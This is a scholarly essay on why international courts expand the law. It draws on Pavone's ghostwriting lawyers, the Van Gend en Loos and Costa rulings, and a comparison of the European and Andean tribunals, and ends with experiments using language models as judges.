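All these studies start with filed cases, so they provide little evidence about quarrels that people settled, abandoned or never recognised as legal disputes. There may be far more of those. Even among filed GATT complaints, 119 of 207 ended before a ruling because the defendant gave way or the complainant withdrew. States filed seven complaints in the 1960s, but they may have had hundreds of other serious disagreements that they left to diplomats.

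The European data don't include the number of national cases in which somebody relied on European law. National judges decide many of these cases without referring a question to the European Court of Justice, and when Stone Sweet and Brunell published their data, nobody had compiled even a sample of them. A rise in references could therefore mean that litigants were invoking European law more often, or that national judges had become more willing to refer questions, which could involve their own ambitions.

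Cases also come disproportionately from people with the means to sue. British courts referred far more questions about sex equality than the courts of any other member state. Stone Sweet and Brunell thought the likelier reason was that women workers in Britain were better organised and had more support from trade unions and a public equality commission, rather than that they suffered the worst discrimination in Europe. A woman with the same grievance in a country without such support would not appear in the data. If the law develops through the cases that people bring, it will develop furthest where litigants are well organised, which need not be where the text is least clear or the grievances are greatest.

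European governments rarely bring complaints themselves. By 2010 national courts had sent the European court nearly 6,000 references, and the Commission had brought some 3,000 cases against member states. The treaty also lets one member state sue another, but Stone Sweet knew of only three rulings in such cases. A treaty between Arden and Belmont that allowed only the two governments to complain might therefore produce very few cases, even if they had many disputes. The GATT record is evidence against this, since only governments could complain under it and they eventually did so often. But they had no Commission to bring cases for them, and their own exporters were pressing them to act.

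An adjudicator can also influence people who never come before it. In France in the 1980s, the opposition learned to threaten to refer a bill to the Constitutional Council unless the government amended it. Parliament adopted hundreds of amendments after debates started by these threats, rewriting dozens of important laws. The government began checking its bills against the Council's decisions before introducing them. A successful threat made a referral unnecessary, so a very effective Council might have received fewer cases than a moderately effective one.

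## Archives and interviews: who started the landmark cases

A court's register shows who sued whom, but not whose idea the lawsuit was or what the judges told one another before deciding it. To find that out, researchers have to interview the people involved or read their papers. Several have done this for the European court and the national courts that referred cases to it.

### National judges who avoided European law

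The political scientist Tommaso Pavone began by looking for ambitious judges. According to the theory of judicial empowerment, national judges sent questions to the European court because the answers let them set aside national laws and defy their own superiors. For *The Ghostwriters* (2022), Pavone interviewed hundreds of judges and lawyers in Italy, France and Germany, spent time in courthouses, mapped thousands of lawsuits and searched court and newspaper archives. His first interviews went badly, and he told Krzyżanowska, in *Ghostwriting the European Union*, that one judge fell asleep during his questions. Replaying the recordings, he noticed judges hinting that they hardly ever considered turning to the European court.

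Pavone's chapter *Renouncing Power and Resisting Change* uses interviews and oral histories with 134 judges to explain their reluctance to refer questions to the European Court of Justice. Most had little or no training in European law, and a judge whose reputation rests on expertise does not want to make a public mistake in an unfamiliar field. Some sent their questions to the European Court of Human Rights by mistake. In a European Parliament survey of about 7,000 national judges, three fifths did not know how to make a reference.

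Judges were also short of time. A judge with a hundred files to clear in a week might need a whole week to prepare one reference, and then have to catch up at weekends. Finally, promotion depended on superiors who might resent a junior colleague for bypassing them. One French administrative judge told Pavone that departing from the case law of the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, would seem to her almost like professional negligence.

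These judges' own motives made them cautious. They resemble the judges Richard Posner describes, who care about leisure and promotion, more than judges who want a larger role for their courts.

Pavone did much of his fieldwork in the 2010s, half a century after the first landmark rulings, so conditions might have changed by then. He answers that law schools in all three countries hardly taught European law in the 1960s and 1970s, that lower courts have always had the heaviest workloads, and that surviving lawyers from the period described the same obstacles. The point about law schools is solid because anyone can check old curricula. The lawyers' memories are weaker evidence because the lawyers have a reason to remember the judges as reluctant and themselves as indispensable.

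### Lawyers who arranged the cases

When Pavone read the earliest references, he kept finding the same lawyers' names. In a draft of his opening chapter, *The Politics of Ghostwriting Lawyers*, he estimates that a few lawyers were behind nearly half of the references that Italian, French and German courts had made by the end of the 1970s. He eventually traced the beginnings of this work in the three countries to 12 teams.

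These lawyers had lived through the Second World War and distrusted state power. Most of the early cases were worth little money. Pavone concludes that the lawyers acted mainly out of idealism and because they enjoyed their influence, unlike the lawyers in Burley and Mattli's theory, who promoted European law because it brought them business.

The lawyers began by finding or creating a dispute. They asked importers, exporters and farmers' associations to break national rules that conflicted with European law, and if nobody was willing, they turned to friends and relatives. Once in court, they gave the judge a memorandum explaining the basics of European law. They also drafted the reference, including the exact questions for the European court. This saved the judge work and made an embarrassing mistake less likely.

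A lawyer named Wilma Viscardini, for example, started *Donà v Mantero* (1976). She was the first woman to practise law in the small Italian town of Rovigo, and had moved to Brussels with her husband, Gaetano Donà, to work for the European Commission. On visits home she found that her friends in the legal profession had no idea what the Commission did. She moved back and gave talks about the European Community, but felt that people listened as if she were telling fairy tales. She decided to bring a case about football because all Italians cared about it. Italy, like most European countries, let clubs employ only its own nationals as players. Viscardini thought this violated the treaty's rules on the free movement of workers, because professional footballers earn a salary like other employees.

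She then recruited Mario Mantero, a friend who had been president of the local football club. Mantero asked Donà, who was still in Brussels, to advertise for players in a Belgian sports magazine. Donà placed the advertisement and asked Mantero to reimburse him. Mantero refused, as they had planned, saying that Italian rules prevented him from hiring foreigners anyway. Donà sued, with his wife as his lawyer, before a justice of the peace who was also a family friend and a practising lawyer. Viscardini wrote the briefs for both sides and the justice's order referring the case to the European court. The court used the case to establish that professional athletes could move freely within the common market.

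In a count of references, this case looks like any other dispute over an unpaid bill. Donà and Mantero had no real quarrel, although the ban on foreign players was real. In Fon and Parisi's model, plaintiffs gain influence over the law by choosing sympathetic judges, but here Viscardini chose the plaintiff and the defendant as well as the judge.

The European court had some choice about which of these manufactured disputes to hear. Sundstrom (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Influencers*, retells Pavone's story of Italian lawyers who wanted to challenge a French tax on imported fortified wine. They had a wine trader in Piedmont send a case of vermouth to a lawyer's aunt just across the French border. The court rejected the dispute as obviously artificial. Pavone says the court was usually much more accommodating because, through the 1980s, it feared having too few cases.

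Since the 1980s, large commercial law firms have adopted the pioneers' methods. Judges in big cities told Pavone that companies now arrive with teams of specialists and ready-made drafts of references. Sundstrom reports that Pavone found these firms concentrate on competition, tax and intellectual property, and neglect consumer and environmental protection. Idealists and corporate lawyers have both supplied the court with cases, but on different subjects, so the law's direction depends partly on what the lawyers want.

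### *Van Gend en Loos*: one case, seven judges

Lawyers could bring a question to the European court but could not control its answer. For *Revolutionizing European law* (2014), the historian Morten Rasmussen searched government, Commission and private archives to find out how the judges decided *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), the ruling that first let private persons rely on the treaty in national courts.

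Article 12 of the Treaty of Rome barred member states from raising customs duties on trade with one another. When Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg adopted a new classification of goods, some duties went up. The Dutch constitution gave certain treaty provisions priority over national law, so Dutch lawyers had good reason to find out whether Article 12 was one of them. Members of the Dutch association for European law brought test cases, and in 1962 the Dutch customs tribunal referred four of them to the European court, including one from the transport firm Van Gend en Loos.

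Michel Gaudet, who headed the European Commission's legal service, had favoured a constitutional reading of the European treaties since the 1950s. In April 1962, before the tribunal's question reached him, he wrote that the Treaty of Rome should apply directly in every member state and prevail over national law.

When the case arrived, Gaudet compared three ways of treating Article 12. First, national courts could apply it as they applied other international treaties, but they would interpret it differently from one another, and German and Italian courts would let later national statutes override it. Second, it could bind only governments, in which case citizens could not rely on it in court and the Commission would have to pursue every violation itself. Gaudet recommended the third, in which the European court would decide which treaty provisions private persons could use, and those provisions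 would prevail over national law everywhere. The Commission adopted this position.

Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands told the court that Article 12 bound only states. Karl Roemer, the advocate-general who advised the judges before they decided, also opposed Gaudet's solution. Willem Riphagen, a Dutch official who had helped to draft the treaty, at first thought his government did not need to file a brief because the court would probably reject the firm's argument.

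Riphagen was nearly right, as the firm won by only four votes to three. Charles-Léon Hammes, the judge responsible for preparing the case, opposed letting private persons rely on Article 12, as did Otto Riese and the court's president, André Donner. Robert Lecourt and Alberto Trabucchi each wrote a memorandum in favour. Lecourt then persuaded Louis Delvaux, and Trabucchi persuaded Rino Rossi.

The evidence for who persuaded whom is thin. It seems to rest on an interview that Rasmussen and Antoine Vauchez conducted in 2008, 45 years after the event, with Paolo Gori, who had been Trabucchi's legal assistant. Trabucchi's memorandum was the only surviving document from the judges' deliberations that Rasmussen knew of. The court has since opened its historical archives to researchers (Rasmussen 2021), who may be able to check Gori's account.

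The split is strong evidence against the simplest version of the demand account. All seven judges faced the same dispute and read the same arguments, and three of them would have given the opposite answer. If the case had come a year earlier, before Lecourt and Trabucchi joined the court in the spring of 1962, the firm might well have lost. Lecourt replaced an economist who had no enthusiasm for the constitutional approach. Trabucchi's predecessor had supported it strongly but tended to antagonise Rossi, whose vote was decisive.

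Trabucchi's memorandum is also a rare record of a judge's reasoning. He argued that businesses needed the same rules in every member state, and that people could accuse the court of dodging the question if it said nothing about citizens' rights. These arguments don't sound like a wish for power, but a judge who wanted power would be unlikely to say so when trying to persuade his colleagues. He also advised the court to leave the supremacy of European law aside "pour le moment" (for the time being), because it would cause constitutional problems in Italy and Germany. This advice is direct evidence for the strategic version of the ambition account, in which judges pursue an aim only as far as they think others will accept.

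It is less certain whether the ruling went beyond what the drafters intended. Rasmussen thinks it did, because the drafters had not designed the preliminary reference as a way for private litigants to enforce the treaty. Joseph Weiler argues that traditional methods of interpreting treaties could have led to the same decision. Rasmussen himself found no document that settles whether the negotiators expected national courts to apply provisions like Article 12.

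### Robert Lecourt's earlier career

If a judge believes in a legal project, that commitment should be visible before his appointment. The political scientist William Phelan has looked for it in the case of Robert Lecourt, a Christian Democratic politician and former justice minister who supported a federal Europe. Charles de Gaulle's government nominated Lecourt even though de Gaulle was sceptical of European integration. Lecourt was the court's president from 1967 to 1976. In *Robert Lecourt As Judge and Writer*, Phelan (2016) calls him essential to the decision in *Van Gend en Loos*.

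In *The revolutionary doctrines of European law* (2016), Phelan traces the doctrines of 1963 and 1964 to ideas that Lecourt had developed as a scholar before he joined the court. Earlier research had found parallels with his 1931 dissertation on French property law. In *Europe's legal revolution and France's Article 49-3* (2024), Phelan adds that Lecourt led the effort to put Article 49-3 into the French constitution of 1958. The article lets the government pass a bill without a parliamentary vote unless the National Assembly votes the government out. Phelan argues that Lecourt supported both Article 49-3 and the European doctrines because he believed that effective government may require limits on parliaments.

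Article 49-3 strengthened the executive, not the courts. If Phelan is right, Lecourt wanted effective government rather than power for judges, and later found that a strong European court could provide it. Designers could not remove this kind of ambition from an enforcer just by ensuring that the enforcer gained nothing from its rulings.

Phelan's argument has weaknesses. Lecourt's writings span decades, so a researcher who knows the later judgments is likely to find passages in them that resemble those judgments. Lecourt could also have taken the doctrines from Gaudet, who was promoting much the same ones. Phelan's book on the court's great judgments also relies on Gori's writings, according to LSE's *Book Review* (2020). Phelan's work and Rasmussen's therefore partly depend on the same witness.

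### *Costa v ENEL*: an electricity bill

In *Van Gend en Loos*, the court left open what should happen when European law conflicted with a national statute. Gian Galeazzo Stendardi, a Milan lawyer and professor who strongly supported the supremacy of European law, soon gave it an opportunity to decide. He objected to Italy's nationalisation of its electricity companies and, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), urged Flaminio Costa, a fellow lawyer, to turn away the new state company's meter readers and refuse to pay its first bill. Amedeo Arena, who reconstructed the case from court documents and interviews, puts the bill at 1,925 lire, or about 22 euros today.

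Two lawsuits followed in the local small-claims court. According to Wikipedia's article *Costa v ENEL*, the justice of the peace in the first lawsuit asked only the Italian Constitutional Court for a ruling. Stendardi needed the second lawsuit to reach the European court. By then the Constitutional Court had refused to give the treaty priority over a later Italian statute, and the Italian government cited that judgment to argue that the European court should not hear the case. The European court heard it anyway and ruled in July 1964 that European law prevails.

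Stendardi supplied the case in *Costa*, but at least some of the judges had apparently chosen the rule before the dispute reached them. That would reverse the order in the demand account, where the dispute comes first and the rule follows. Trabucchi had recommended postponing the question of supremacy, not rejecting it. Donner said publicly in 1963 that the court would presumably have ruled in favour of supremacy if *Van Gend en Loos* had required it to decide.

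The two rulings gave the court little practical authority at first. In *The transnational politics of judicialization*, the French sociologist Antoine Vauchez compares later lawyers' account of the rulings to a foundational myth that leaves out much of the history. Rasmussen found that the Commission, the European Parliament and associations of European lawyers promoted the rulings through conferences and pamphlets, but that national administrations could easily ignore or contain them. In his view, the rulings took full effect only after governments agreed in 1986 to create a single market and could no longer risk being seen to disregard European law.

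He also thinks this weakness protected the court from an override. Governments cared more about farm policy and British membership, and they never all wanted to attack the court at the same time.

### Did the lawyers still need willing judges?

In *The Judicial Construction of Europe, from the Bar and the Bench*, a review of Pavone's book in Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies, Florian Grisel doubts that persuasion by lawyers could have been enough. Lawyers cannot refer questions to the European court, so each needed a judge to do it. Grisel asks why those judges agreed. Perhaps they had studied with the lawyers, belonged to the same associations or shared their political ideals. They may also have had an interest in the outcome, in which case the theory of judicial empowerment "cannot be entirely wrong".

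Pavone says that most national courts resisted, but that novel arguments appealed to a few judges, especially when the lawyers did the drafting. He also found that judges who cared less about their careers were more open to change. The justice of the peace in *Donà* fits this description, because he was a practising lawyer and probably did not depend on senior judges for promotion. Pavone told Krzyżanowska that earlier scholars had confused an outcome with a process. European law gave national judges more power, but that does not mean they invoked it to gain power.

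This is a good answer about national judges, but it does not explain why the European court ruled as it did. The 134 judges in Pavone's chapter sat in national courts and had no part in writing the European court's doctrines. Pavone does not claim that lawyers built the European Union single-handedly. Rasmussen and Phelan's evidence about the doctrines points to judges and Commission officials with strong aims of their own.

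Lawyers therefore did not push a passive European court into expanding the law. The passive adjudicator in this history was the justice of the peace in Rovigo. He does not seem to have wanted a larger role for his court, and Viscardini wrote everything for him, but the order she drafted and he signed led to a ruling that applied throughout the Community. Lawyers with their own aims can thus supply the ambition a passive adjudicator lacks.

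They could do the same under the treaty between Arden and Belmont if it let private persons bring cases. A Belmont lawyer who wanted tighter limits on AI could ask a friend's laboratory to split a training run, arrange for somebody to sue, and send the enforcer a well-argued draft of a broad ruling. An enforcer with no aims of its own might reject the draft, as three of the seven judges would have done in *Van Gend en Loos*. But if it usually adopted the best argument it received, and only people who wanted broad rulings sent it well-argued drafts, it would end up carrying out their aims.

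## The European and Andean courts: the same design, different results

We cannot tell from the European court's history whether a similar court would have expanded the law without Lecourt, Gaudet and the lawyers who arranged the cases. A South American court provides a partial answer. In 1969 Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru agreed to build a common market with European-style institutions, but without a court. After disputes over whether the common rules were valid in national law, the governments set up the Andean Tribunal of Justice, modelled on the European court. It began work in 1984. Alter and Helfer treat the two courts as a natural experiment, a comparison in which some possible causes are the same without a researcher having arranged it. If a court's formal design and its judges' desire for power determine how far it expands the law, the two courts should have behaved alike.

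### How close the copy was

In both systems, national judges can refer questions to the court, and a central secretariat can bring complaints against governments. Judges serve renewable six-year terms, publish no dissents and can lose office only for serious misconduct. Governments must agree unanimously to change the court's jurisdiction. Both founding treaties prohibit new barriers to trade between members and let common institutions pass laws that apply directly.

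The caseloads were close too. Between 1960 and 1985 the European court issued 305 decisions on complaints of non-compliance and 1,808 preliminary rulings. Between 1984 and 2007 the Andean tribunal, which served a smaller population, issued 85 and 1,338. Alter and Helfer put the averages at about 86 and 72 cases a year. (Spread over all 24 years, the Andean total gives only 59, but the tribunal issued no preliminary rulings before 1987.)

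They and their colleague Maria Florencia Guerzovich coded all 1,338 Andean preliminary rulings on the community's website, including what each dispute was about and how it began. They closely read the rulings that broke new legal ground, and interviewed more than 40 lawyers, judges and officials in Peru, Ecuador and Colombia. For Europe they relied mainly on earlier scholarship, especially Weiler's. So they compared the whole Andean docket with the European rulings that scholars had found most important. The 1,808 European rulings also covered matters such as customs classifications and migrant workers' benefits, and the study does not report how many expanded the law. The comparison is most reliable where both courts faced nearly the same question.

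### Supremacy without the consequences

One such question was whether Andean law prevails over national law. The tribunal said that it does in its first preliminary ruling, in 1987, although the case involved no conflict between the two. It cited *Costa*, in which the European court had done much the same, and a 1980 declaration in which the member states had accepted the principle. The treaty's negotiators had also assumed that their court would follow the European doctrines. By Alter and Helfer's definition, the doctrine was therefore expansionist in Europe but not in the Andes, where governments knew about it when they copied the European model.

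The tribunal also adopted a softer version of supremacy. In *Simmenthal* (1978), the European court had instructed every national court to set aside any national law that conflicted with European law. The tribunal cited this ruling in 1988 but described supremacy as a rule about which law to apply first. The conflicting national law is not repealed, and courts can apply it again if the Andean rule changes.

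The two courts also differed over what states may do in a field where the community has powers. The European court held that some of these powers, such as those over foreign trade, were exclusive, so a member state could not legislate there even if its law conflicted with no community rule. It also held that the community had powers the treaty did not mention, including a power to conclude treaties binding on the member states. The Andean tribunal let governments pass any laws they needed to carry out an Andean rule, as long as those laws did not obstruct it. It called this principle *complemento indispensable*, or "indispensable complement".

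The difference would matter to Arden and Belmont if their treaty let a joint agency regulate training but the agency had made no rule about saved parameters. An enforcer that followed the European approach could forbid Arden from making its own rule, while one that followed the Andean approach would let Arden legislate until the agency acted.

### The Reynolds Aluminum dispute

The closest Andean parallel to *Van Gend en Loos* is the Reynolds Aluminum dispute, over new duties that Colombia imposed on imports from Venezuela. The tribunal rejected a first lawsuit in 1987 because private parties had no right to bring one. The dispute came back in 1990 as a preliminary reference. As in *Van Gend en Loos*, a private party argued that the founding treaty itself barred a government from raising tariffs on a neighbour's goods.

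Colombia replied that the member states had in effect amended the treaty by later adopting a free-trade programme that let each of them exempt a list of products. The tribunal agreed, ruling that governments could do as they liked with the products on their lists. In a later round in 1993, it had to consider which of three sets of rules governed the dispute. It explained all three and left the national court to choose, although one of them gave the state complete control over the product.

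Alter and Helfer point out that the tribunal could have treated the lists as part of Andean law and decided what belonged on them. It would then have supervised every exemption from free trade. A litigant had offered the judges this role, but they gave it to somebody else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges take whatever power they can get.

The different results do not show that the Andean judges wanted less authority than the European ones, because the law was different. The firm in *Van Gend en Loos* faced no programme of exemptions. Alter and Helfer (2011), in *Legal Integration in the Andes*, explain that the Andean lists were a political compromise. Poorer states had expected new regional industries in return for opening their markets. The investment never came, and the lists let them go on protecting sensitive products. A judge who simply followed the law could have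 upheld that compromise. The firm also won *Van Gend en Loos* by only one vote, so the two cases could easily have ended the same way.

### The exception: patents and trademarks

Only 35 of the 1,338 preliminary rulings concerned anything other than intellectual property, and 1,285 arose from challenges to a national agency's decision to grant or refuse a trademark, patent or similar right.

Demand therefore differed greatly between the two courts, despite their similar totals. Outside intellectual property, national courts sent the Andean tribunal fewer than two questions a year, so it had far fewer chances than the European court to build a law of the common market. We cannot treat the comparison as two courts responding differently to the same demand. But the Andean caseload does show that a court can hear many cases without gaining much reach. Most of the tribunal's rulings were narrow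 and technical, and they left governments free to do nearly everything they had been doing. Nor did the caseload depend on much regional trade, since it came from people seeking patents and trademarks.

The tribunal did become bold in this one field. In the early 1990s the governments adopted detailed common rules on patents and trademarks, partly to prepare for joining the World Trade Organization. The rules were ambiguous and incomplete, and agencies and litigants kept asking the tribunal what they meant. The tribunal answered with doctrines the texts did not dictate. It held, for instance, that when two companies agree to use similar trademarks side by side, the agency need not register both, because it must also protect consumers from confusion.

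Two decisions in 1996 went further. In the first, Ecuador had agreed with the United States, under pressure from the American drug industry, to protect certain drugs already patented elsewhere. Ecuador relied on a clause in Andean law that allowed states to "strengthen" intellectual property rights through their own laws or treaties. The tribunal ruled against Ecuador, holding that a state could add to the common rules but not contradict them. In the second, the tribunal claimed exclusive authority to interpret Andean intellectual property law and to define how it related to other treaties on the subject.

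In 2001 the Andean tribunal applied the same approach to Viagra. Andean law prohibited new patents on a known drug merely because someone had found a new use for it. Ecuador and Venezuela defended such a patent by invoking a World Trade Organization agreement. The tribunal held that Andean law prevailed over that agreement too. The European court avoided answering a similar question about European law and world trade rules.

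This appears to fit the demand account, since the same tribunal, with the same powers, was bold where questions kept coming and cautious where they did not. But judges who merely followed the governments' lead might have acted the same way, because intellectual property had unusually detailed common legislation and the tribunal said openly that governments had transferred more sovereignty where they had legislated more. The Ecuador case is difficult to explain that way, because the tribunal interpreted the clause Ecuador cited against the government, even though Alter and Helfer regard the clause as seemingly unambiguous.

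### People who ask for rulings and put them into effect

Alter and Helfer attribute the tribunal's boldness in this field to the national patent and trademark agencies. Governments had reorganised these agencies in the early 1990s and staffed them with lawyers trained in Europe and the United States. Registration fees funded the agencies, which made them fairly independent. Few people in the region knew the new law well, so the agencies asked the tribunal for guidance. They also wanted its backing in conflicts with foreign firms and their own governments. They then used its rulings to decide later applications, and the tribunal's doctrines in turn came to reflect the agencies' preferences.

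The European court had similar allies across a much wider range of law. The European Commission helped pay for legal associations, journals, conferences and professorships. At the associations' meetings, the court's judges could find out how academics, national judges and ministry officials would receive a new doctrine.

For example, at a 1964 meeting of German specialists, with officials from the court present, the respected legal scholar Hans Peter Ipsen urged the court to find supremacy in the Treaty of Rome itself. Maurice Lagrange, the advocate-general in *Costa*, had suggested leaving the question to national constitutions. The judgment in *Costa* came soon after the meeting and closely followed Ipsen's argument. Several judges apparently favoured supremacy already, so Ipsen may not have persuaded anybody, but the judges could now expect eminent lawyers to defend it.

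In the Andes, Alter and Helfer looked for equivalents and found only scattered individuals. Germán Cavelier, who brought the tribunal's first case, had held a senior post in Colombia's foreign ministry when the Andean treaty was negotiated and hoped to strengthen international law. The obvious organisation to support the tribunal, a regional association of jurists, cared more about dictatorship and human rights abuses. The Andean secretariat hired it in 2003 to teach national judges about Andean law, but the plan had to be scaled back for lack of money.

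Alter and Helfer's earlier study of the references, *The Andean Tribunal of Justice and its Interlocutors*, describes national judges as mostly "passive intermediaries" who did not ask provocative questions. Pavone later found that most European judges were reluctant too, so this finding now looks less distinctive, although in Europe lawyers did much of the work for the judges.

Supporters of this kind both ask for broad rulings and help make them effective, two roles that the demand account tends to combine. A dispute over alcohol in Colombia shows why the second matters. The Andean secretariat had found that municipal rules on alcohol discriminated against imports. In May 1998 Colombia's Constitutional Court declined to enforce that finding, and six months later the tribunal held that the rules violated Andean law. The private litigant then asked another high court, the Council of State,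 to review the rules, and that court referred the question to the tribunal. The tribunal repeated what Andean law required but, unlike the European court in *Simmenthal*, did not tell the judges to set the rules aside. The Council of State ruled against the litigant, and Colombia remained in breach. The litigant had supplied a suitable case and asked for a strong ruling, but nobody with power in Colombia was prepared to carry one out.

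It is less clear that supporters come before bold rulings. Helfer and Alter (2013), in *Legitimacy and Lawmaking*, recount how the European court invited national judges to Luxembourg for discussions and good dinners to encourage references, so the court partly created its own supporters. In the Andes, lawyers told the researchers they doubted the tribunal would welcome creative arguments, so they had little reason to make any. The tribunal's lack of supporters could therefore be a result of its caution as well as a cause.

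### Were the Andean judges modest or strategic?

The alcohol ruling also suggests that the judges feared defiance. If they held back only because they expected Colombia's courts to ignore them, their caution is what the strategic version of the ambition account predicts. Alter and Helfer lean towards this reading in their later work. In 2011 they called the tribunal's approach perhaps "politically prudent", and in 2013 they attributed it to the judges' understanding that they lacked the political and legal support to do more. On this reading, the comparison refutes the view that judges always seize power when the rules permit, but it does not show whether these judges wanted more power.

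The tribunal's boldness in intellectual property also suggests that its judges were strategic, advancing where the agencies were sure to follow them. Judges who were modest by temperament should have been modest there too. Yet other decisions fit neither type well. In 2003 a former lawyer for the Andean secretariat brought a case about pesticides, hoping for a ruling that would push Colombia to protect people better. The tribunal explained the existing rules and refused to give the authorities further guidance. In 2005, as the community was entering a political crisis, the tribunal told a national court that it must disregard a Colombian tariff that the secretariat had annulled. Alter and Helfer admit that their explanation of why the tribunal departed from European doctrine is somewhat speculative.

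Alter and Helfer examined several of the other differences between the courts. They found no sign in their interviews that governments chose Andean judges for their legal philosophy. The Andean countries mostly scored between 7 and 9 out of 10 on a standard index of democracy, which weakens the case that political instability made their court cautious. France scored only 5 from 1958 to 1968, when the European court issued its founding doctrines. Latin American legal culture is not a convincing explanation either, because Colombia's Constitutional Court and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights both confronted governments and expanded the law in the same region.

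The two courts' early rules of access did differ. Until 1996 private parties could not complain directly to the Andean tribunal about a government, and the treaty barred it from examining the facts behind a preliminary reference. Member states then removed the first restriction and relaxed the second. Comparing the same tribunal before and after this change is in some ways better evidence than comparing courts on two continents. If the restrictions had been holding the judges back, their preliminary rulings should have become more specific. Alter and Helfer found only one preliminary ruling up to 2007, issued in 1998, in which the tribunal examined the facts. Wider access did not make the tribunal much bolder outside intellectual property, even though governments had become more united behind the common market.

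Trade is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the courts' different results. In 1958 about a quarter of French, Italian and German trade was with other member states, and by 1972 the share across the Community was between 40 and 60 per cent. Trade among the Andean countries rose from about 3 per cent of their total to a peak of roughly 10 per cent in 2002. In 2010 Alter and Helfer found it implausible that this difference explained the courts' behaviour, partly because European governments in the 1960s did not obviously regard integration as vital to their economies. But in 2013 they conceded a good deal to Stone Sweet by giving low regional trade as the reason why local demand for integration was weak and private litigants challenged so few national laws. Firms with little at stake across the border do not sue or pay for associations and test cases, so low trade may explain why some of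 the courts' potential supporters were missing.

### West African judges who asked for more power

Helfer and Alter's 2013 article adds a third court with a similar design, the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). When a private litigant brought a lawsuit there, the judges expressly declined to follow the European court's example and dismissed the case. The judges then campaigned outside the courtroom for wider jurisdiction, and the member states agreed to let private persons bring human rights complaints.

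The West African judges evidently wanted their court to do more, whether for the court's own sake or for the people it would protect. A researcher who read only their judgment would have classed them as modest, and could misread other cautious courts in the same way. The campaign also shows that judges can want more authority without using interpretation to get it, which is harder to see in the European history, where the two appear together.

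The member states' explicit consent to the court's jurisdiction did not protect the court from their attacks. Gambia called that jurisdiction an affront to national sovereignty after the court received credible evidence that Gambian security forces had detained and tortured people. Helfer and Alter conjecture that governments attack courts because of the political effects of rulings at home, whether or not the rulings expand the law.

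Two other African courts took on human rights cases without waiting for their member states to authorize it. From 2007 the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community inferred the power from its general authority to interpret the community's treaty, and it ruled against Zimbabwe's seizures of land from white farmers. Member states suspended the tribunal in 2011 and in 2012 adopted a protocol that removed private parties' access to it. The East African court did much the same from 2007, but by 2013 its member governments had objected only in their arguments before the court. A strategic theory would not lead us to expect that court to extend its authority, because those governments had responded to an earlier ruling by adding grounds for removing judges.

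The European court had also begun to review human rights without a mandate in the treaty. It did so reluctantly, under pressure from national courts, whose cooperation mattered most and which would not otherwise accept the supremacy of European law. At first it reviewed only the acts of European institutions, so the expansion had little effect on governments. Member states later wrote the power into the treaties. In southern Africa, by contrast, the expansion directly affected a government, and the other member states sided with that government against the tribunal.

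## Experiments with language models as judges

Researchers who study human courts have to infer what judges want from their rulings, interviews and careers. A language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, is easier to study in some ways. It has no salary or prospect of reappointment to influence its rulings, and a researcher can give it the same dispute hundreds of times, changing one fact. Researchers have used this method to examine how models treat precedent, unclear wording and skilful advocates. It is harder to establish whether a model has aims of its own.

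### A war crimes appeal in four versions

Eric Posner and John Yoo had argued that independent tribunals perform no better than dependent ones. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) studied a judge with no career at stake, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tried on 31 US federal judges and on law students. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

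A judge who simply applied the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character. GPT-4o and the students did this. Sympathy influenced the federal judges, however, and precedent had less effect on them.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They told it to take sympathy into account, and they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but neither instruction worked. When the model mentioned the sympathetic facts, it dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote and they lightly edited, attributes the failure to something "deeply embedded in its architecture". The experiment shows only that these instructions failed, and a model with different training might have responded to them.

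The comparison includes only 31 human judges, so about eight read each version if they were spread evenly. Running GPT-4o many times does not make up for this, because repeated answers from one model are more like one judge answering repeatedly than like many judges answering once.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a second experiment, which Posner described in a lecture in April 2026. Participants had to decide which state's law governed a car accident, some under a fixed rule and others under a looser standard. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made no errors. But an "error" here meant a departure from the most straightforward reading of the law, and a judge who departs from that reading under a loose standard may be using discretion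 that the standard gives her.

Posner calls the models formalists, but he doubts that this is a compliment. He says law students are formalists too, and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

Formalism can both limit an enforcer's authority and preserve its expansion. A formalist enforcer will not stretch a treaty to help a state it feels sorry for, but it will follow an expansive precedent as faithfully as a cautious one. After *Costa v. Enel*, a formalist on the European court would have kept applying the supremacy of European law, even if she would never have invented it. Likewise, if the enforcer's first ruling on Belmont's three training jobs is broad, a formalist enforcer will keep it broad. Neither of Posner's experiments examined a first ruling of this kind, because both involved existing law.

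### Questions the text leaves open

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compared people and language models deciding whether somebody had broken a rule. Lawyers used to doubt that machines could handle such questions, usually on the grounds that software could not recognise features of a new case that matter but that no rule mentions. The paper concluded that this "may no longer be the case". Memorised examples could not easily account for the models' answers, though the models still differed from people in systematic ways.

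The most direct evidence on gap-filling comes from the grading of essays for the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers with the same materials. Where the grading regulation prescribed how to score an answer, all 29 agreed closely. But the regulation left some points open, such as whether an answer that omitted the decisive legal citation should drop to a lower tier or only lose marks within its tier.

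The examiners split two to one on those points, and both readings were coherent. But 22 of the 26 models were in or near the range of the two examiners who agreed, and only one came close to the third examiner's reading.

There were only three examiners, so the "majority" reading is the view of two people, and another three might have divided differently. The more striking result is that 26 models resolved an open question in nearly the same way. Suppose Arden and Belmont appoint a panel of seven models from different companies, hoping they will be as independent as seven judges. A unanimous vote would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the models may share a reading for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The judges in *Van Gend en Loos* divided four to three, which at least showed that the court had made a choice.

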